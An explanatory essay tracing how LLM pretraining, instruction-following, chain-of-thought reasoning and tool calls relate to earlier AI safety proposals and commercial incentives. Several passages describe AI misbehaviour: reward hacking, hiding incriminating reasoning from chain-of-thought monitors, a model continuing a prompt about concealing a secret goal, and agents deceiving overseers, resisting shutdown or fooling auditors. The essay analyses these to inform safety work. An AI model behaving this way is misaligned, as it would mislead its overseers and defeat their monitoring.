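# AI properties that safety researchers wanted and industry adopted for commercial reasons

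## Three properties and how a language model comes to have them

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. Products like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and companies increasingly use them as agents, which search the web, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including harm that could result if a capable system pursued aims nobody intended. Researchers in that field proposed safer ways of building advanced AI well before today's products existed, and three features of the products resemble what they asked for. First, the models begin by learning to imitate human writing. Second, they take instructions and work through problems in ordinary language. Third, they act by sending separate requests to outside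 software, and the owner of that software can record or refuse each request.

Companies seem to have given models these three properties mainly because the results were better and cheaper. That complicates the case for deliberately promoting safer designs, since persuading companies to do what they would have done anyway achieves little. Companies that keep the properties only for profit would also have no reason to keep them if another design became more profitable.

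### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. The model receives the start of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum discussion, and predicts what comes next. Whenever the prediction is off, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

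A text predictor is not the product that anyone wants to sell. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why developers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, train one all the same. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story about a man whose former colleague wants his recommendation for a job he is after himself, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. Accurate prediction of human writing therefore requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, and also an ability to simulate the people who write and the characters they write about. The human-imitation prior is the tendency that pretraining leaves behind: the model's default is to produce what a human writer would plausibly produce. ("Prior" is the statistician's word for an expectation held before new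 evidence comes in.)

A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant if a developer prompts it with the right kind of transcript. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper, used fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, and the model responded in the same way.

Developers train the model further to make it a better assistant. Fine-tuning on human preferences, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers that people rate highly and penalises it for answers they rate poorly. Outcome-based reinforcement learning bases the reward on the result of an attempt, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests, regardless of the steps that led to it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that under the older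 recipe of pretraining and human feedback, nearly all the pressure on a model came from material that people had written or judged. Outcome rewards don't come from such material, and they leave room for reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Developers have mostly used outcome-based training to teach models to write a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model sets out in text before it answers or acts. A model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new piece of text, and a hard problem needs more steps than one pass allows. Writing down an intermediate result helps because the result becomes part of the input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working in a maths problem. The *International AI Safety Report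 2026* gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and constructed a justification for it. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and answered correctly.

A tool call is a model's structured request for outside software to do something, such as run a search or a program. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, describes five steps: the application sends the model a request and a list of tools; the model returns a tool call; the application, not the model, runs the corresponding code; the application sends the output back; and the model answers or makes another call. A language-model agent is a model that uses tools and notes in a loop like this to carry out a task with many steps.

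### One request, from question to answer

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a documentation page for programmers, traces a simple request through Claude Opus 5.5. A user asks what the weather is in Paris. The programmer's application forwards the question with a description of one tool. The description gives the tool's name (get_weather), a line of English on what it is for, and a specification that it takes a location as text. Both the user and the programmer address the model in ordinary language, much as they would a person.

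The reply begins with a chain of thought, which opens with "The user wants to know the current weather in Paris" and then notes that a suitable function is available. A computation about weather tools could take another form, but this one reads like a person's note, in first-person English, because the model learned from human writing. The tool call follows in a standard data format, with an identifier, the name of the tool and the input, "Paris".

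So far the model has only produced text, and the application decides whether to run the lookup, refuse it, or ask a person. In the example, the application runs it (the sample code uses a placeholder value of 88) and returns the temperature in Fahrenheit under the same identifier, so that a log can match each request to its result. The model's reply then gives the temperature in Paris as 88°F and adds 31°C in brackets, a conversion that neither the user nor the tool supplied.

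A longer task repeats the cycle, and the settings affect how much of the reasoning an observer can read. In Anthropic's other example, the model must calculate the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and compare it with the monthly average. Without interleaved thinking, the model writes its reasoning once, calls a calculator, and then queries a database without further explanation. With interleaved thinking, it makes the same tool calls but writes a note after each result, so an observer can also read why it queries the database. On simple requests, the model may skip the chain of thought altogether. Programmers sometimes see only a summary of the reasoning. For example, a sample run in the Claude Cookbook, Anthropic's collection of worked examples, requests the thinking in "summarized" form. The model's developer may be able to read more of the reasoning than anyone else.

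### The safety benefit claimed for each property

The claimed benefit of human imitation is that a model's behaviour would be familiar. Marks and colleagues argue that if an assistant is something like a character assembled from human writing, its dangerous behaviour should have recognisable causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than drives with no human counterpart. Fine-tuning also appears to reuse many of the internal representations formed during pretraining. A model that deceives its users would therefore represent the deception much as it represents deception by people in its training text, and researchers have plenty of such text to study.

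Imitation makes a model's behaviour easier to recognise, but the model can still imitate bad motives. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that any later training encouraged this, so the stories are the likelier source. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, and it may apply less to models trained with more reinforcement learning.

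The claim for ordinary language is that people can read what a system was told and follow how it reached its answer. This idea predates reasoning models. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested that systems acting only through text might be easier to control than ones that take physical actions, and that people would understand their explanations more intuitively than a robot's. It also warned that explainability is not automatic, because something has to give the system an incentive to produce true explanations, and that warning has held up well.

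Korbak and colleagues make a more exact argument about the chain of thought. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones during each step, and it can return to the earlier layers only through text the model has already written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought. People can usually understand this text because pretraining leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as humans do, so readable reasoning depends partly on human imitation. An automated monitor can then read the text for signs of trouble, and models caught misbehaving have often written things as plain as "Let's hack". Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, especially its misbehaviour, from what the observer can see of it.

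The argument is weaker for easy tasks, where a model doesn't need to write anything down, and Korbak and colleagues concede that a harmful act may not require much reasoning. They also note that a model could write down harmless steps while keeping incriminating ones internal. One reason to trust the chain of thought is that outcome-based reinforcement learning does not grade it directly, so it is under less pressure to look good than the final answer is.

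Tool calls should make actions narrow enough to inspect. A person or a program can examine a request before it is carried out, refuse it, and keep a record. The Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting models to outside software, describes such checks. Servers that offer tools "MUST" validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The specification uses the weaker "SHOULD" for the measures closest to safety researchers' concerns, which are a human able to "deny tool invocations", confirmation before sensitive operations, and logs for audit. An application can therefore meet every requirement without anyone monitoring its tool calls.

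How narrow a call is also depends on the tool. OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in what the application already knows. A refund tool, for example, might take no input because the application supplies the order number, so the model can use it only to request one refund on one order. A call to a tool that runs any program the model writes is also separate and can be logged, but it may do almost anything.

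### How to tell whether safety advocacy mattered

The alignment tax is researchers' term for the extra cost or lost performance of building the safer version of a system. ("Alignment" means getting a system to try to do what people want of it.) Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this field's early debate took place, describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning the system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one, while the maximum tax makes the aligned system useless. Christiano proposes getting companies and governments to pay the tax, or lowering it, for example by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align. Promoting safer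 designs is a way of lowering it.

The tax can also be negative, when the safer version is the better product. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* allowed for this by labeling its measurements "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". It compared models with and without the transcript that made them act as helpful assistants and found a small loss that did not depend significantly on model size. On one reading test, formatting changes moved the scores by much more. Chain of thought is a clearer case of a bonus. Hashim credits it with most of the recent advances in reasoning and describes the gain for monitoring as an additional benefit. But a bonus can become a tax. Hashim also relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model does more of its computation before writing anything down, which would get more performance from a smaller and cheaper model but leave less to read.

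A negative tax makes it likely, but not certain, that companies would adopt a design unprompted. Somebody still has to find the design and invest in it, and advocacy might make that happen sooner. Three questions help to determine whether advocacy made a difference.

1. Did safety researchers ask for the property beforehand? A dated proposal counts if a reader could recognise the later systems in it. A general wish for AI that people can understand does not.

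2. What reason did the adopters give? OpenAI's guide introduces tool calls as a way to give models access to new functions and data. Even its option to restrict a model to a subset of the available tools, which looks like a safety measure, comes with a different rationale: it saves money by letting the system reuse stored computation. Stated reasons are incomplete evidence, though, because the same companies employ people with both motives. Korbak and his co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

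3. Would companies have adopted it if nobody had argued for it on safety grounds? This is the question of counterfactual adoption, and nobody can observe the answer. The best clues are the size of the commercial gain, whether people with no interest in safety hit on the same idea independently, and whether firms that show little concern for safety use it as well.

The claim that industry arrived at these properties without safety advocacy therefore needs checking, and the answer differs among the three. Anthropic's researchers explain pretraining by what it teaches a model to do, and the documentation for tool calls mostly describes their usefulness, along with some safety provisions. Written reasoning proved useful because it improved performance. Plain-language instruction is harder to classify, because some of the early work on turning a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions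 was alignment research, as the title of the 2021 Anthropic paper indicates.

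## What safety researchers asked for, 2012 to 2021

Safety researchers described systems with something like each of the three properties before companies sold them. They worked separately over about a decade and produced mostly essays and online posts, because the technology needed to test their ideas was still weak. They also disagreed. Some wanted AI to learn as much as it could about human judgement, while others thought this knowledge was dangerous in itself.

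### Tools that advise and agents that act

Early discussions of advanced AI often assumed an agent that would do whatever scored highest on its utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped to make such an agent safe by finding a utility function that agreed with human values. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from this approach above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the function was safe.

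Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", and his main example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, choose another route or ignore the advice. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise a quantity P, given data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool presents the calculation in a form the user can follow, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can have the system explain A instead of doing it.

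Karnofsky used "tool" to mean the whole AI system, which a person uses, whereas the tool in a "tool call" is a piece of ordinary software that the model uses. But he came close to the modern arrangement when he answered the objection that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that the system could take its data as fixed and explain what further data would be useful and why. He added that programmers might also allow it a small set of safe, simple actions, such as queries to Google's programming interface, and could drop human review for kinds of request that experience had shown to be harmless. Companies now deploy agents in much this way, with a list of permitted requests and human approval that the owner can require or waive.

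Karnofsky thought people should assume by default that advanced AI would be tool AI, because practically all existing software could already run as a tool. He was predicting tool AI as well as recommending it, and companies that kept building tools would not have needed his advice.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 and extended since, Gwern predicted that companies would move from AIs that give advice to AIs that act. One reason was that human checks limit speed. If they take up a fraction h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, better software can at most double its speed. Another reason was that customers prefer the result to the advice, as a traveller wants to reach the destination rather than receive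 directions. Gwern illustrated what happens to the human overseer with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later the humans mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, and by around 2007 human errors as trivial as a misclick increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents would be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, and when to consult a memory or a database will get more from the same resources than one that only answers questions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached the level of a professional player by predicting the moves in human games, and it became superhuman only after it played against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act,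 in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and it doesn't address safety. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents.

Plans that a tool proposes but doesn't carry out also pose a problem. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the same site as Karnofsky's, points out that a tool AI asked for the best plan has to consider everything its owner can use, including the AI itself. Since the AI is the most powerful of these, the best plan may be to let it act. Gwern raises the more ordinary difficulty that the user sees only a summary, which might leave out the plan's most important drawback.

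Gwern's economic forecast has held up better than Karnofsky's. AI companies are now trying to build agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want them and that building them makes business sense. Karnofsky's separation of calculation from action has partly survived, because in a tool call the model only outputs a request and another program carries it out. But he wanted a person to decide whether to act on the model's output, and often the request is carried out without anyone making that decision.

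### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler disagreed with both the Singularity Institute and Gwern. Drexler, an engineer who had earlier written about nanotechnology, thought researchers had been picturing advanced AI too much like a mind. He proposed that they look instead at what AI systems do, which is provide services such as translation, image recognition and search. His "comprehensive AI services" would together cover every task people might want done, including developing new services, without any single agent in charge.

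Translation shows why Drexler considered this safer. A translation system maps one text to another and then stops. It might improve by learning history, psychology and chemistry, and could in principle know more than any person, but good training would make it use all of that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. Drexler therefore distinguished how much a system knows from how much it tries to do. He also separated development from use, so that a service would not rewrite itself while running. Its developers could test a fixed version before release and learn from its mistakes afterwards.

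Drexler accepted that the inside of each component might stay opaque. Control would come from the boundaries between components, which set the information each receives, the resources it can use, and the other services that check its work. One service could propose a plan and a competing one could criticise it. A client could also consult either one separately, which is impossible with a single agent. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a general argument for logged, separate requests.

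Drexler also wanted something like the human-imitation prior, though as a separate component. Following a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he proposed training systems to predict human approval and disapproval from existing text and video, including news, fiction, law and advice columns. Other services could then consult these predictions. For example, a car might drive to wherever its passenger chose while a large model predicted whether people would object to how the car drove.

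He was unusually direct about commercial incentives. With his services model, he was partly describing what the industry already did and partly advising it to continue. He called this fortunate, because safety strategies "will be more readily adopted if they align with" the momentum of AI development. In alignment-tax terms, he recommended the design because he expected the tax to be zero or negative. His report is therefore a poor test of whether advocacy works, since by his own account the industry was already moving toward that design.

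Part of Drexler's forecast failed. He argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over services, and he wrote little in his report about a single model that could do most of the services itself. Companies now sell the same general model for translation, programming and conversation, and the division into bounded parts is mostly in the requests that the model sends to other software. But Drexler did count stable agents with a defined task as one kind of service, and a programming agent that finishes its assignment and stops fits that description fairly well. He also conceded that people could combine services into something that behaved like the agents he hoped to avoid.

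### Human approval and small questions

In a 2014 essay on approval-directed agents, Paul Christiano looked for a safe way for AI to act. He described a system that estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible next action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This agent chooses the action a that maximises E[R(a)], where R is the person's rating of the action itself, whereas a goal-directed agent maximises E[U(outcome) | a], the expected score of the action's results.

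A goal-directed agent has a reason to deceive its overseer, or to resist being switched off, whenever that leads to a higher-scoring outcome. An approval-directed agent avoids deception because it expects the overseer to rate it poorly. This works only if the agent predicts the ratings accurately and the overseer's judgement is worth following, and people are poor judges of plans they don't understand.

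Christiano's remedy was to have the AI itself help the person. Over 2016 and 2017 he developed this into a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to produce on its own the answer that the person and the copies reached together. Copies of the new model replace the old ones, the person can now tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doubted in 2018 that this would work. He thought it would be extremely hard to produce an imitation accurate enough to preserve someone's intelligence and good character.

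The scheme also assumes that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces. Ought, a research non-profit, called this factored cognition and tested it with people in place of models. In an experiment reported in 2020, its staff wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the false claims because the arguments for them contained an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

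Disagreement matters here because an argument with more steps has more chances to be wrongly rejected. If judges wrongly reject a sound step one time in ten, an argument with five sound steps passes about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one with twenty passes about 12% of the time. Splitting a question up makes each judgement easier, but the conclusion then depends on many judgements, so the method needs either very reliable judges or a way to check them.

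Christiano's proposals resemble today's systems most closely of all the early ones. Human feedback training rewards what people approve of, and agents break large tasks into smaller ones in ordinary language. Christiano has since pointed out that his 2016 scheme already called for models trained on human feedback to solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and dividing up the work. His influence is also the easiest to trace, because he went on to work on human feedback at OpenAI. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models.

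### The case against modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued that this line of work carried a risk the field had neglected. They used "human model" to mean any part of a system that learns what people prefer, approve of or do, or that imitates how they think. They noted that Christiano's scheme relied on such models, as did most other practical proposals, including one in which two AI systems debate before a human judge.

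Their main argument concerns independent audits. Suppose an advanced AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and experts test the AI on invented city data before they trust it with the real city. Its designs look sensible and come with good supporting evidence. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about people, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good, because the AI had no way to aim for their approval. If it also has a detailed model of what people find convincing, it may have found a design that satisfies the experts but serves passengers badly. P(good | looks good) is therefore lower for the AI that understands its judges. Similarly, an exam score is a weaker measure of what a student knows if the student prepared from past papers.

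This problem remains even when a system has no model of humans. Developers who reject every design that looks wrong, and adjust the system until it produces one that looks right, are themselves selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this pressure weaker because it operates only when people review and rebuild the system, while a system that models people optimises against their judgement all the time.

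They also worried that mistakes could do more harm in a system that models people. If programmers accidentally reversed the sign of an objective, a system meant to solve puzzles would fail to solve them, but one that represented human preferences might work towards what people least want. A good psychological model also makes manipulation easier, since it can be used to predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Someone could also threaten a system that cares about human values by threatening the things people value. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people who pursue goals might come to contain something that pursues goals of its own. They thought that human modelling increased this last risk only slightly.

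Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged the drawbacks of their advice. Ordinary requests are vague, and nobody knew how to turn them into exact specifications without a machine that understands what people mean. Even a transit system is for people, so its designer can hardly ignore them. Human models might also perform best. So they asked for research without human models to continue "alongside the approaches that rely on human models". MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) summarised the request more strongly, as a call for the field to begin prioritising such work.

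An important objection to the audit argument is that people can oversee a system's reasoning more easily if the system expresses it in terms they understand, which requires knowing something about them. A system that knew nothing about people might be less able to deceive an auditor, but it would be harder to audit except by its results. Which effect matters more probably depends on the task, since writing advertisements requires a theory of human weaknesses and designing transistors does not.

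Kumar and Garrabrant proposed discouraging the development of human models by favouring some lines of research over others. They observed that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment seemed much less likely to acquire such models than one trained on human text and video. Leading companies chose human text because it supplied both useful skills and an understanding of vague requests, and Kumar and Garrabrant had listed much the same points as difficulties for their proposal. So industry's adoption of the human-imitation prior did not simply fulfil a wish of safety researchers. Some of them had wanted the opposite, but had no cheaper or better product to offer instead.

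### Paying authors to write out thoughts

The clearest request for readable reasoning came from MIRI, which had spent years on theory and was pessimistic about most practical plans. In November 2021, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, based on the hypothesis that training a language model to write out its thoughts could make it easier to understand. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, said he had little hope for plans that depend on AI having thoughts that people can interpret. But he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence on whether current models could produce such thoughts at all.

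MIRI chose text adventures, games in which one participant, the dungeon master, describes a scene and the other types an action. Language models could already run such games with modest success, and a thoughtful author could explain why the story went as it did. MIRI wanted authors to write out the dungeon master's thoughts at every step. In its example, a student at a magical academy hears a shout during a zombie attack. The thoughts record that the student's roommate recognises the voice, knows that the person shouting is a fire mage, and doesn't know that the mage is attacking a zombie. The story itself shows only the resulting remark, in which the roommate says he hopes nobody sets the academy on fire.

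Authors had to mark each kind of thought. They used plain text for reasoning about events in the story, round brackets for reasoning about the story as a story, such as what the player might be wondering, and square brackets for facts to remember. MIRI also allowed thoughts about the thinking itself, for example when the dungeon master notices that the plot has stalled and goes back to rethink it.

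MIRI wanted each complete game, or "run", to have about 1,000 steps with some 250 words of thoughts in each, which came to around 300,000 words and two months of a skilled author's time. It guessed that it would need about 100 runs, or 30 million words. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs that met its standard, and a further $1 million to whoever could show they could produce a hundred.

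MIRI then planned to retrain a large model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, in two modes. One would predict the next thought from the story so far, and the other the next piece of story from the story so far plus a thought. Training would minimise the log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what the author wrote. MIRI had two tests of success. An untrained observer who read the thoughts should be able to predict what would happen next, and editing a thought should change the story correspondingly. The editing test is more demanding. Without it, a model might produce plausible commentary that had no effect on its output, and a reader would learn nothing from it about how the model worked.

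Soares recognised that the technique could also improve performance, and expected it to produce more coherent plots and fewer contradictions about the story's world. MIRI treated this potential commercial benefit as a reason for secrecy. In mid-2021 it tried to produce the dataset privately to avoid speeding up AI development in general, and it went public only because the work was slow and other people were publishing related results.

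The dataset never reached the planned size. In January 2022 MIRI accepted a partial run of 266 steps as an example for others. By March 2023 it had withdrawn the $20,000 prizes for new work and was paying $10 a step. Its instructions for authors show that each writer needed a lot of selection and feedback before getting a contract. Recruitment stopped in October 2023. In its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced the project's closure and admitted that it had obtained neither the new kind of dataset it had hoped for nor a manager who could build an organisation to produce one. It added that the field had moved on and that data it could have used in 2022 might no longer be useful.

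In January 2022, researchers at Google published chain-of-thought prompting, which got models to write out their reasoning from a few worked examples. MIRI had asked for the right property and included a good test for it, but the industry turned out not to need MIRI's method.

The table lists the proposals by year, with what each one actually produced.

| Proposal | Property wanted | Artefact produced | Year |
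|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Karnofsky) | Advice, with people deciding whether to act | Essay | 2012 |
| Approval-directed agents (Christiano) | Actions chosen by predicted human approval | Essay, later a training scheme | 2014 |
| AI services (Drexler) | Bounded tasks, with checks between components | Technical report | 2019 |
| AI without human models (Kumar and Garrabrant) | Little or no knowledge of human psychology | Essay | 2019 |
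| Factored cognition (Ought) | Reasoning in small steps that people can judge | Experiments with human participants | Reported 2020 |
| Visible Thoughts Project (MIRI) | Written thoughts that shape the output | Sample and partial runs | 2021 |

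## Learning from human text brings human-like models and plain-language use, 2018 to 2022

While MIRI was trying to buy 30 million words of written thoughts, OpenAI and Google had already trained models on far larger amounts of ordinary text. The companies chose this text because it was cheap and a model could learn many things from it at once. Models trained on it imitated humans almost automatically. Making them usable through plain language took more work, some of it done by safety researchers. Written reasoning began as a way to get more maths problems right.

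### Why predicting the next word produces imitation

During pretraining, a model does not name a single next word. It gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, which consists of words and fragments of words called tokens. The training software then checks how much probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. The measure is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave the writer's word w the probability q(w), the loss for that word is −ln q(w). A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. If people continue a certain passage with the word w a fraction p(w) of the time, the average loss on that passage is

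L(q) = −Σ p(w) ln q(w),

where the sum runs over all possible next words.

Suppose the training text contains the passage "The capital of Australia is" many times, followed by Canberra 80% of the time, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%. (These figures are invented.) The table compares three models.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
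| Confident | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.937 |
| Matching | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.613 |

For the confident model, the sum is 0.80 × 0.020 + 0.15 × 4.605 + 0.05 × 4.605 = 0.937. For the matching model, it is 0.80 × 0.223 + 0.15 × 1.897 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.613. The confident model gives better answers about geography, but pretraining penalises it more, because it gains a little whenever a writer names Canberra and loses far more whenever a writer names Sydney. Training would adjust its weights until it made this mistake about as often as the writers do.

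No other set of probabilities does better than a match. The difference between any model's loss and the matching model's loss is

L(q) − L(p) = −Σ p(w) ln [q(w)/p(w)].

For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. Setting t = q(w)/p(w) shows that the sum Σ p(w) ln [q(w)/p(w)] is at most Σ [q(w) − p(w)], which is 1 − 1 = 0 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The difference is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q(w) = p(w) for every word. The remaining loss, 0.613 here, measures how unpredictable the writers are, and further training cannot remove it.

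The fractions p(w) depend on all the text before the word. Nearly every geography textbook names Canberra as Australia's capital, while a list of popular misconceptions may well name Sydney. To keep its loss low, a model has to infer from the earlier text the kind of document and the kind of person writing it. This is why Anthropic's researchers could turn a text predictor into a crude assistant by putting a few sample conversations in its prompt.

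Nothing in the formula is specific to people, however, so the human-like behaviour comes from the human text. Training with the same loss on records of Go games produces a program that plays like the recorded players, which is how AlphaGo started. The proof also describes an ideal that no real model reaches, and it concerns only the output. Two systems could compute identical probabilities in quite different ways, so a low loss is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than of human-like writing.

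### Cheap text and one model for many tasks

In the first GPT paper, from 2018, OpenAI's researchers argued that labelled examples, such as sentences marked as positive or negative, were scarce, while unlabelled text was plentiful. They therefore pretrained a model on thousands of unpublished books, and then needed only a modest labelled set for each task. A year later they trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages and tried some tasks with no labelled examples. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, because people on the web often write that before a short version. The model produced summaries without specific training in summarising, though they were not very good.

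With GPT-3, OpenAI made this the main way to use the model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described each task to the model in text, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model continued the text. They did not adjust its weights for any task. They noted that existing methods needed thousands or tens of thousands of examples for every new task, whereas a person can usually manage with a few examples or a simple instruction. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its general type. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it learned from 300 billion tokens, and its ability to pick up a task from a few examples improved especially quickly with size.

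Ordinary language became the way to operate the system because a text predictor takes only text as input. A programmer who wanted a translation wrote text that a translation would naturally follow. Anyone could read this input, although it wasn't yet an instruction.

OpenAI's stated reasons for this were the cost of data and the generality of the result, and safety researchers had not clearly asked for it. Christiano's scheme relied on models of human judgement, and Drexler wanted one as a separate component, but Kumar and Garrabrant warned against human models in February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2. Other companies arrived at the same method without prompting from the safety field. Google released BERT, which learned by filling in words missing from text, within months of the first GPT paper, and by mid-2022 it had three families of large language model, LaMDA, PaLM and UL2.

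People who worried about AI safety helped to build GPT-3. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark co-wrote its paper, and soon afterwards left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. They may have made large language models arrive sooner, but there is little sign that anyone needed to persuade a company to train on human text instead of something else.

### From continuing a page to following instructions

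GPT-3 continued text, so it often didn't do what the user asked. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more suggestions for stories. When they asked what a certain list in a computer program was for, it gave four multiple-choice answers without choosing one. Both replies are reasonable guesses about a web page, since a page with one writing exercise probably has others. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used the vocabulary of safety research, calling the objective of predicting the next token on a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following instructions "helpfully and safely".

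Their remedy also came from safety research. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and others published a way to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from human preferences. People compared short clips of behaviour, and the system learned from their choices what to aim for. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, credits Jan Leike with pioneering the method at DeepMind. OpenAI then tried the method on the style of short texts and on summaries. InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' model, was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. Leike was one of its two leaders, and Christiano was a co-author.

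They trained InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer.
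3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This step used about 31,000 prompts and needed no further human labels.

InstructGPT resembles the approval-directed agent that Christiano described in 2014, with the reward model predicting the approval. But its reward model learned from quick judgements by paid contractors, while Christiano had imagined what a person would think after long reflection.

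The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The two had the same architecture, so training on human data had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size. At equal size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with solved examples. Training the largest InstructGPT took about one sixtieth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, which Ouyang and colleagues put at 60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that time a better investment than training a bigger model.

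These strong results measure contractors' preferences, which are not quite the same as users' interests. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, followed OpenAI's written guidance, and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the tastes of a few people.

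Safety improved less evenly. On tasks that required sticking to information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the request. When asked for toxic text, it wrote far more than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. Following instructions makes a model a much better product, but whether it also makes the model safer depends on the instructions.

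The new training initially carried an "alignment tax", a loss of ability on other tasks. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reduced the loss by mixing in updates during reinforcement learning that kept the model good at predicting its pretraining text. This version beat GPT-3 on one test but still lagged on others. Ouyang and colleagues were safety researchers who wanted to make a safer method commercially attractive, and a technique with a high alignment tax might not be adopted.

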